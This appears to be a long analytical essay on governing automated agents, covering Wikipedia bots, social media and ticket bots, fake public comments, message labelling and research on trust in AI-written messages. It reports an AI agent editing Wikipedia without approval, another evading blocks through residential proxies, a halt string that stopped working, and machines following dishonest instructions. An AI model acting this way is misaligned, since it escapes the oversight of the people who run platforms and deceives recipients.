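*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) repeated the analysis and examined what the edits did. One supposed fight between bots concerned the article on relations between Japan and the United States. A volunteer changed the article's title, so a bot called Xqbot updated an old page that forwarded readers to it. Seven months later, another volunteer changed the title back, and a bot called DarknessBot updated the forwarding page again. The usual measure counts this as DarknessBot reverting Xqbot, but both bots were doing the same job with the same code. Only the volunteers had disagreed, over the article's title.

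Most of the other reverts were similar. Geiger and Halfaker found 561,936 cases of one bot reverting another on articles in seven language editions, and in about 94% of them the reverted bot never reverted back. They estimated that at most 4% were real conflicts, and more likely about 0.5%.

In the real conflicts, complaints worked quickly once somebody noticed the problem. A bug in one bot made it delete references that another kept restoring, and the two reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages. The owner switched off the faulty bot soon after other editors complained, then repaired it. In another case, two bots formatted a link differently and reverted each other 41 times over two and a half years before anyone noticed.

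Geiger and Halfaker have the better argument, because a count of reverts can't distinguish conflict from maintenance. Both were experienced Wikipedia editors who had worked for the foundation that runs it, which gave them some reason to defend its system, but they published their data and code for others to check. Their figure measures only conflict between bots, so it leaves out newcomers who gave up after an anti-vandalism bot removed their first edit, a problem they mention from earlier research. The guesthouse keeper is more like those newcomers than like another bot.

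The approval system also suits narrow tasks. The policy generally bars unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, even spelling corrections, because the owner can't foresee every mistake. Almost everything a personal agent does depends on context. After a short trial, a committee could approve a bot that repairs forwarding pages, but it couldn't learn much from a short trial of an agent asked to "deal with my old travel bookings".

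### An agent that never applied

In March 2026, an OpenClaw agent running on Claude began editing Wikipedia under the name TomWikiAssist and created several articles without applying for approval. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who check new articles recognised AI writing, the agent admitted it was an AI agent, and an editor then blocked the account. Gizmodo reported that the agent wrote on its blog, "I hadn't filed for approval, I was editing at scale, I got blocked. Fair".

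The block worked as it would have on an older bot, but the agent was harder to find. Older bots were often noticeable because they edited so fast, while this agent edited at a person's pace. Volunteers identified it by its prose, which is a less dependable clue because models' writing changes.

Another safeguard failed, apparently because the owner removed it. An editor posted a string of characters that causes Claude to stop responding, and the agent stopped posting. When an editor tried the string again about a week later, it had no effect. The agent's public code suggested that the owner had modified the agent in the meantime. The agent then accused an editor of harassment on its own discussion page, and administrators stopped it from editing that page too.

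The agent had also volunteered a full name for its owner. Editors couldn't be sure the name was right, and Wikipedia has strict rules against revealing people's identities. An approved bot's page avoids this problem because the owner supplies the link to their own account.

Editors reported a second suspected agent on 19 March. It ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. That month, Wikipedia tightened its rules on AI-generated text. The earlier rules only barred people from using AI to write whole new articles. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the change, worried that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day", according to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*.

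### How many accounts on social media were bots

Social networks found bots harder to control because they had no approval system for ordinary accounts and many bot owners wanted their bots to pass for people. These bots sent spam, inflated follower counts and made political opinions look more popular than they were. Platforms responded by setting rules on automation and suspending accounts. In 2022, Twitter also introduced an optional label for bots that named the account of the person running them.

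It is hard to say how well this worked because estimates of the number of bots differed. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite an estimate that bots wrote 24% of all tweets in 2009. In 2017, Onur Varol and colleagues estimated that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. Twitter told investors for years that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of the daily users it could show adverts to.

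These figures don't necessarily contradict one another. A few very active bots can write a large share of tweets while making up a small share of accounts. The researchers were counting automated accounts, while Twitter was counting false or spam accounts, which would exclude a bot that posts weather warnings. Twitter also might not count a bot as a daily user if it posts through a programming interface and is never shown adverts.

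Detection errors also matter. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 accounts are bots, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the human accounts. It flags 4,000 bots and 9,500 human accounts, so a researcher who counted the flags would report that 13.5% of accounts were bots, when the true figure was 5%. If the platform suspended every flagged account, about 70% of the suspended accounts would belong to people.

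Personal agents make this counting problem worse. When Ruth writes some of her posts and her agent writes the rest, her account is partly human and partly automated. A detector would have to classify each post rather than the whole account, with much less text to analyze.

### California's bot disclosure law

Since July 2019, California has banned some deceptive uses of bots. A person may not use a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so influence a vote or encourage a purchase or sale. Someone who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable, and the law places no duty on platforms.

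California's bot law seems to have had little direct effect. The state's attorney general doesn't appear to have announced a case under it in more than seven years. Some companies may have labelled their bots because of the law, but there are no before-and-after figures showing how many did. To bring a case, the state would have to find whoever was behind an anonymous account and then prove that they intended to deceive, which is a lot of work for one misleading message.

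The law would rarely apply to an agent like Ruth's. It defines a bot as an automated account where all or nearly all the activity comes from something other than a person. If Ruth also uses the account herself, it probably isn't a bot, however many messages her agent sends. The law also applies to public-facing websites and apps, so it may not cover a private email, and it requires an intent to mislead, while Ruth didn't intend to deceive the keeper. Europe's newer disclosure rule avoids some of these gaps because it doesn't require that intent.

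### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, asked for public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. It received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

Broadband companies spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced about 8.5 million of the comments, or roughly 50 cents a comment. The campaign paid marketing firms known as lead generators to collect supporters' names, and six of them cheated. Hot Air's *NY Attorney General finds 82% of public comments on net neutrality* (2021) quotes the finding that nearly every comment and message from the campaign used a real person's name and address without their knowledge or consent. One firm had copied details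 stolen in a data breach.

A 19-year-old computer science student in California used a script to submit more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality under invented names. That was nearly as many fake comments as the industry's campaign against net neutrality produced, and that campaign cost millions of dollars.

The comments were useful even if nobody at the FCC read them. Law&Crime quotes an email in which a broadband executive and former FCC chairman said he wanted the chairman at the time to be able to "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position". The comments also harmed the people whose names appeared on them, by attributing to them, on the record, opinions they may not have held.

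The legal response came four years later, long after the FCC had repealed the rules. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had known about the fraud and didn't conclude that they had broken New York law. The FCC could have made fakes harder to submit by checking that commenters controlled the email addresses they gave, but it had made commenting as easy as possible.

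Repetition helped people find the fake comments in 2017, because many reused the same sentences or swapped in synonyms. That clue was becoming less reliable by 2019, when Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health programme for people on low incomes. His comments made up more than half of those the government received. People who tried to tell them apart from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the government about the comments, and it removed them.

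Personal agents add a case that isn't fraud. If 100,000 owners each ask their agent to write a comment, all the comments may express real people's views, but an agency can no longer treat a long, individual letter as a sign that the sender cares a great deal. Checking identities would remove fake comments, but it wouldn't show how much each sender cares.

### Ticket bots and the BOTS Act

Ticket resellers use software to buy seats as soon as they go on sale, then charge fans more for them. Ticket sellers responded by limiting purchases and checking names, payment cards and internet addresses. In 2016, Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act, which makes it illegal for anyone, with or without software, to bypass the technical measures that enforce a seller's posted ticket limits or buying order.

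The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced the first cases in January 2021, more than four years later. It accused three New York brokers of using automated software and hundreds of fake accounts to buy more than 150,000 tickets. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the FTC brought no other cases until after an executive order in 2025, when it sued the broker Key Investment Group, Live Nation and Live Nation's subsidiary Ticketmaster.

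In July 2026, the FTC settled with another broker, Elite Events, which had allegedly used 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets to a Metallica concert with a limit of six per buyer. The brokers paid much less than the headline amounts of their settlements.

| Settlement | Tickets involved | Penalty | Amount to pay | Payment per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three New York brokers, 2021 | More than 150,000 | Over $31 million | $3.7 million | About $25 |
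| Elite Events, 2026 | More than 100,000 | $10.7 million | $300,000 | Less than $3 |

The brokers pay the rest only if they turn out to have lied about their finances. Elite's owners had paid between 50 and 270 dollars for each Metallica ticket and resold them for between 100 and 400, so paying less than three dollars a ticket wouldn't deter many people. The settlement also bans them from using multiple accounts to get around ticket limits, which may hurt them more. But a reseller who sees only a small risk of being caught, years later, can still expect to make money.

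The practice hasn't stopped. In October 2026, the Justice Department sued another broker, Reps and Company. According to WSOC TV's *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes* (2026), the government alleges that the firm bought over 18 million tickets and earned $120 million reselling them. No court has ruled on those figures. If they are roughly right, this one broker bought far more tickets than all the brokers in the two settlements combined.

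Elite also shows how hard it is to write a law about bots. The FTC alleged that the company had hired hundreds of people, many of them abroad, to buy tickets under different names. Fans lose the seats whether people or software buy them. According to FOX 5 DC's *FTC sues Maryland ticket reseller for violating purchase cap*, Key Investment Group argues that Congress meant the Act for "malicious software" and that the FTC is misusing it. The text of the Act supports the FTC, since it prohibits getting around the controls by any method.

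Ticketmaster can block buyers, but it may not always have wanted to. The FTC alleges that it enabled scalpers and profited from their resales, and in September a judge ruled that the company must face the lawsuit (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). Live Nation responded in a filing that the FTC was punishing Ticketmaster for other people's abuse (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*). Whoever wins, a company that earns fees on resales has less reason to stop resellers than Wikipedia's volunteers have to stop a faulty bot.

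An ordinary owner could also break this law. If Ruth asks her agent for two concert tickets and it buys two through her own account, she has stayed within the limit. If it opens extra accounts to improve her place in the queue, it may have bypassed a control that protects the buying order. Ruth probably wouldn't know it had done this, and neither would the fan who lost a place.

### Conditions that went with success

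The table lists three conditions that might explain the different results: a shared mark for automated activity, someone who could exclude offenders, and an owner other people could identify.

| Automation | Shared mark | Who could exclude it | Was the owner identifiable? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email auto-responders | A header, unevenly used | Each mail host, for its own users | Usually | One side can stop a loop; no reliable count |
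| Wikipedia bots | A flag on the account | Any administrator | Yes, through a linked account | About 0.5% of bots' reverts of each other were conflicts |
| Social media bots | An optional label at most | The platform | Often not | No agreement even on how many there were |
| Public comments | None | The FCC, which didn't check identities | No, the names were stolen or invented | Nearly 18 million of 22 million were fake |
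| Ticket bots | None | The ticket seller | Not easily, because of fictitious accounts | Few cases and small payments |

The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is whether the bot's owner could be identified. Twitter and Ticketmaster could close accounts, but that wasn't enough because the owner could open another under a new name. On Wikipedia, the bot flag, the link to the owner and the threat of a block work together. An owner who ignores complaints loses the right to run a bot and may damage a reputation built over years of editing.

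The owners' motives, rather than the rules, could explain these outcomes. People who ran auto-responders and Wikipedia bots mostly had nothing to gain from causing trouble, so they were willing to label their software and fix it. Ticket brokers made money by hiding and would have ignored any voluntary header. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of motives. The rules probably did some good, though, because the well-meaning owner of the faulty Wikipedia bot learned of the bug only after someone complained.

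Most owners of personal agents are more like Wikipedia's bot owners than ticket brokers. This is a good reason to use labels, contact details and sensible defaults, which the owners are likely to accept. But self-interest helps less than it did with mail loops, which filled the responder owner's own mailbox. A false demand doesn't affect Ruth unless the keeper complains and she reads the complaint.

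The record on fines is discouraging, but it doesn't show that law is useless. The BOTS Act left a small number of officials to find people who were hiding. A law requiring mail hosts or framework developers to provide a label and a way to complain would instead apply to organisations that regulators can already find.

### Fluent messages from a real person's account

Earlier automation was often easy to recognise because it was repetitive. An out-of-office notice used the same words every time, spam went to thousands of people at once, and a Wikipedia bot made the same small change on page after page. People could ignore this output at a glance, and filters could look for the repetition. An AI agent can write to 200 guesthouses and mention a different booking, date and sum in every message, so each owner has to read the message properly to find out whether it is wrong.

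When an agent uses its owner's account, a second clue is lost, which is the bot's separate account. Wikipedia bots have their own accounts, so Wikipedia can flag the whole account, but a flag on Ruth's mail account would wrongly mark the letters she writes herself. The sender's reputation doesn't help much either, because Ruth's years of ordinary correspondence make the mail host more likely to deliver her agent's false demand.

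A mark on each message would avoid this, and the Auto-Submitted header already provides one. OpenClaw could add "auto-generated" to the messages an agent sends unprompted and "auto-replied" to its answers, without waiting for any of the newer identity schemes. The mark would help the keeper only if mail programs displayed it. The standard would also need a rule for drafts that an owner approves. It forbids "auto-generated" on messages that a person has written, but doesn't specify how much of the writing the person must do.

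Mail hosts would then have to decide what to do with marked messages. Sending most of them to the spam folder would encourage owners to hide their agents, as a platform's ban on agents does. If hosts instead set a daily limit on marked messages to new addresses, an owner with a few genuine questions for guesthouses would have little reason to remove the mark.

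## What delegated messages do to trust between people

If mail programs labeled every message an agent sends, Ruth's friends would know which of her letters she hadn't written. They might think less of those letters, or of her. Without labels, they can only guess, and they may come to doubt letters she did write. Researchers have studied both reactions since at least 2019, mostly among strangers in sessions lasting a few minutes.

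### Suspicion and who it falls on

In an early test, years before personal agents, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019, *AI-Mediated Communication*) showed people short Airbnb host profiles and asked them to rate, out of 100, how trustworthy each host seemed. People had written all the profiles, and the researchers changed only what they told participants about who had written them.

Participants distrusted hosts only when they thought that AI had written some of the profiles and hosts had written the others. When one group believed that an AI system had written every profile and another believed that the hosts had, both groups gave an average trust rating of 66.6. In the last of three experiments, which had 208 participants, one group had to guess who wrote each profile. Participants in that group gave hosts an average rating of 78.3 when they felt sure a person had written the profile,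 and 61.7 when they felt sure it was AI.

That gap of nearly 17 points probably overstates the effect, because someone who dislikes a profile may suspect AI wrote it for that reason. A fairer comparison uses the profiles that an earlier panel had found machine-like. When participants heard that AI had written some of the profiles, their ratings of the machine-like ones fell by about 3 to 5 points relative to the others. Openly labelling those profiles didn't prevent the drop. AI hadn't written any of the profiles, so the hosts who were trusted less had written their own in a style that happened to sound mechanical.

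In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) had 219 pairs of online workers discuss a policy question by text for about seven minutes. Some participants could use "smart replies", the short ready-made answers that mail and chat apps suggest, and their partners couldn't see which messages came from these. Using more smart replies made people seem more cooperative and made their partners feel closer to them, perhaps because the suggestions tend to be cheerful. But participants gave worse ratings to partners they suspected of using smart replies, even after the researchers accounted for how much those partners had actually used them.

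The participants weren't good at guessing whether smart replies had been used. The correlation between suspected and actual use was 0.22, so actual use accounted for only about 5% of the variation in suspicion. The benefit of actual use may not extend to personal agents, because someone who taps a smart reply has read the message and chosen the answer, while an agent's owner may have done neither.

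### What a letter shows about its writer

A condolence letter mainly shows its reader that someone took the time to think about them. Effort is a credible sign of commitment because it demands something of the sender, as Schilke and Reimann argue in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), and people who don't care are less likely to make it. *Human 2.0?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and relationships, concludes that people object less to the AI itself than to the sense that the sender has outsourced the effort. This would explain why Rob Pike was so angry about a thank-you email that openly came from an AI, since no person had taken the trouble to thank him.

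Effort matters more in some messages than in others. A guesthouse keeper probably doesn't care who typed a question about check-in times. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites earlier research in which users of AI writing tools considered them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for personal ones. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) cites findings that people may see an AI-written apology as hollow and want more personal signs before they forgive.

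Agents can devalue letters that people write themselves. Suppose Ruth falls ill and 100 friends hear about it, 40 who care about her a great deal and 60 who care less. A long letter takes an evening to write, so 36 of the devoted friends write one and only 6 of the others do. Agents then make letters easy to send, and another 28 arrive, 4 from devoted friends who find writing hard and 24 from the rest. The share of letters from devoted friends falls from 86% to 57%. If Ruth can't tell which letters agents wrote, even a letter that a friend spent an evening writing is now weaker evidence that the friend is devoted to her.

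| What Ruth receives | Letters | From devoted friends | Chance that a letter's sender is devoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters before agents | 42 | 36 | 86% |
| All letters, with no labels | 70 | 40 | 57% |
| With labels: letters people wrote | 42 | 36 | 86% |
| With labels: letters agents wrote | 28 | 4 | 14% |

The 36 devoted friends still spent an evening writing, but Ruth now learns less from their letters because she can't distinguish them from the agents' letters. Labeling the agents' letters would solve this problem for her and for the 36. But it would be unfair to the four devoted friends who needed help, because Ruth would probably take them for lukewarm friends.

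The 28 senders who used agents have a reason to leave their messages unlabeled. Ruth would put the chance that such a sender is devoted at 14% if the message were labeled, and at 57% or more if it weren't. Labels would help Ruth but hurt the senders who would have to add them.

### Why owners may keep quiet

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants in total, in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less than people who didn't. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025).

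Trust still fell when Schilke and Reimann softened the disclosure by saying that a person had reviewed the AI's output, or that the AI had only proofread. Describing AI as just a tool didn't help either, according to EGADE Business School's *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, so Ruth's friends may not be persuaded if she defends her agent that way. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, which suggests that people who comply with Europe's new disclosure duty will still be trusted less.

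Most published examples concern paid work, where a client may feel entitled to the professional's own labour. Friends might mind delegated messages more than clients do, because effort matters more between friends, or less, because they have other reasons to trust each other.

Schilke and Reimann also found that people who used AI lost even more trust when somebody else exposed it than when they disclosed it themselves. That gives owners a reason to disclose, but only if exposure is likely. If, for example, an owner would lose 18 points of trust by disclosing and 36 by being exposed, she would lose less on average by staying silent as long as the chance of exposure is below one half. The chance may well be lower than that. *The Disclosure Dilemma*, a 2025 study of public health messages, found that readers didn't suspect AI in professional-quality text when nobody disclosed it, but their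 trust in the source fell substantially if they found out later. An owner whose agent uses a platform that bans agents has a further reason to say nothing.

These experiments measure how much people trust a sender, not how much they should. If the guesthouse keeper in Porto had known that an agent wrote the demand for 180 euros, he would probably have trusted it less. He would have been right to, and he might have asked Ruth to check her booking before he spent a morning on it. An experiment that recorded only his trust in Ruth would make disclosure look harmful.

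A named assistant account could make it easier to be honest about using an agent. If the agent writes from Ruth's own address, a friend who finds out has reason to doubt every message from that address. If the agent has its own labelled account, Ruth can let it arrange dinners there and keep her own address for letters she writes herself. Her friends would have to trust her to stick to this, but those who know her well can judge over time whether she does. The experiments described here didn't test such an arrangement.

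### An impersonator built from ten years of messages

Ruth's friends might hope to recognise her without any label. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) used the Personal Imitation Game to test whether people can recognise someone they know in this way. A judge texts for up to ten minutes with two players who both claim to be someone the judge knows. One is that person and the other is an impostor. The judge and players discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so that the judge can't ask about something only the real person would know, such as a birthday present.

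Even without AI, the judge identified the right person in only 17 of 30 rounds among groups of friends, which isn't reliably better than tossing a coin.

The paper's lead author then built an AI impostor of himself. He gathered 434,085 messages sent between 2013 and 2024 from six apps, and added a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word account of his life that took him an hour to write. For each reply, the software looked up the 50 most relevant passages in the archive and passed them to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro along with the test, the notes and the account. He needed no special hardware or extra training of the model, and each request cost about four cents.

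Twenty of his friends, all men, took part. They had known him for six and a half years on average, and the researchers didn't tell them beforehand that AI was involved.

| The judge's choice | Rounds | Rounds in which the judge picked the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI or a friend imitating the author | 10 | 7 |
| The AI or the author himself | 20 | 7 |

Neither result differs reliably from chance. Against the real author, the AI's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 57%. Researchers would need about 85 rounds to have a good chance of distinguishing a 35% success rate from 50%. When the researchers asked after the game whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected it.

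The AI would be harder to catch in everyday life in one respect, because the judges knew that one player was lying and Ruth's friends would have no such warning. Newer models would probably also do better than the one in the study, which Google has already retired. But a ten-minute conversation about an elephant is a narrow test of whether an AI can pass for a friend. One judge recognised the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. Others caught the AI because it exaggerated his habits, using too many emojis and repeating the same greeting three times. One was suspicious because it let an insult pass when the author would have argued.

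The archive contained messages involving 2,949 friends, colleagues and partners who hadn't explicitly consented, and the author had sent only 39% of the messages. While sorting them, he reread exchanges with former partners and confidences from friends who have since died. He removed names and sensitive conversations, and a researcher watched every session for leaks and saw none. Few people who build an agent at home would take as much care.

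Such archives are now easy to connect to an AI assistant. In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that the other person in each conversation gets no notice and can't opt out. They want messaging apps to provide both notice and an opt-out, because the app can reach that person and an outside AI company often can't.

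Instructions for impersonating someone can also move between agents. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Learn to Be You*, studied "persona skills", which condense someone's past conversations into a file of instructions that other agents can use. They invented 50 people, simulated 2,500 conversations with them and tested the files in three agents. The files preserved each person's personality and writing style, and the agents reproduced both. Removing private details helped only partly, because it mostly hid habits of speech and left background and personality exposed.

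This benchmark used fictional people and relied on a language model for much of the scoring, so it can't show how often a friend would be fooled. But it suggests that a stranger who copied such a file from Ruth's computer could imitate her without seeing her mail.

### Asking a machine to cheat

People who get a message from an agent may also wonder whether it is honest. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) gives them some reason to doubt it. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine report them. The results were nearly the same in two studies with about 1,400 participants in all.

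| How participants reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Did it themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The less explicitly participants had to ask for a lie, the more of them cheated. An owner who tells an agent to "get my deposit back" also names a goal and leaves the method open, but she does it in words. When participants wrote instructions in their own words, only about a quarter asked for any cheating, and they didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked people to. The dial's figure of 15% is therefore a poor estimate of agent owners' honesty.

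Machines were more likely than people to follow dishonest instructions. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, found that people carried out fully dishonest requests in the die game 42% of the time and machines 93% of the time. In a game about reporting income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. The most effective remedy was to add an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions. The models tested included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and newer ones may refuse more or less often.

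### Secretaries, form letters and auto-replies

Optimists can point out that people have long accepted messages the sender didn't write. Secretaries drafted their employers' letters, companies sent form letters, and out-of-office notices became routine. Some evidence supports the optimists. Jakesch and colleagues found no loss of trust when participants believed AI had written every profile, so suspicion might disappear once everyone uses an agent. Smart replies also made conversations friendlier, as long as nobody suspected their use.

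Form letters and auto-replies are a weak precedent for messages delegated to AI agents. People didn't read out-of-office notices as signs of affection, so those notices didn't make personal letters less convincing.

Secretaries are a better comparison, since a letter they drafted could pass for their employer's own. But having to pay secretaries limited how many letters employers could send, and a secretary could object to a dishonest one. Judging by the die game, about 42 of 100 human assistants would go along with a request to cheat outright, compared with 93 of 100 machines. People also seem to regard the two kinds of help differently. In a teaching blog post that discusses Schilke and Reimann's experiments, Glessmer (2025) reports that students trusted a teacher less for using AI to grade their work than for using a human assistant.

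An end to suspicion would not be a full recovery either. If all 100 of Ruth's friends had an agent write to her, she would have no reason to single anyone out, and her trust in each of them might not change. But 40 of the 100 letters would come from devoted friends, the same share she started with, so she couldn't learn from the letters who cares. She would probably pay more attention to visits and phone calls, which is reasonable but hard on friends who live far away or can't easily leave home.

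Ober writes that the penalty for disclosure may shrink as people get used to AI, but Schilke and Reimann say on the University of Arizona's website that it is unclear whether this will happen. In their experiments, participants who liked technology reacted less strongly to disclosure, but even those who often used AI trusted people less when they disclosed using it. So far, familiarity alone doesn't seem to remove the penalty.

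The optimists are probably right about invoices, appointments and other formal messages, where readers mainly want correct information. They have much less support on apologies, condolences and thanks.

### Following friends for two years

Almost all of this evidence comes from short experiments with strangers or imagined colleagues. The Personal Imitation Game used real friends, but they played for only one evening. Most of the research also concerns text that a person chose to send. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that trust research has mostly examined systems that recommend or inform, and that an agent that sends an email also raises the question of whether it should have acted at all. That study covers the trust and regrets of students who used an agent, and the people who receive an agent's messages may see things differently.

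A messaging company could work with researchers to follow several hundred groups of friends for two years. All members would agree beforehand that some of them might use agents. The researchers would then randomly assign each group to have agents for none of its members, a fifth of them, or nearly all of them. In half the groups with agents, the app would label each message an agent wrote. The researchers would have to assign whole groups rather than individuals, because one person's agent can make friends suspicious of everybody else.

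The researchers could use questionnaires to track how much the friends trusted one another, but the friends' behaviour would be more informative. They could count how often friends wrote, called and met, and whether they helped when one of them asked for a lift or a loan. They could also record how often someone mistook a friend's own message for an agent's.

The most important participants in such a study would be those without an agent. If their friends trusted them less than people in the agent-free groups trusted one another, suspicion would be harming people who write their own messages. If labels prevented this, the case for requiring them would be strong, even though they reduce trust in agent owners somewhat. If the difference disappeared in the second year without labels, the optimists would have good evidence that people adapt.

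A much cheaper project would be to repeat Schilke and Reimann's grading experiment every year with the same wording and a similar mix of students. If the 16% loss of trust fell to 2% or 3% by 2030, owners would have much less reason to hide their agents.
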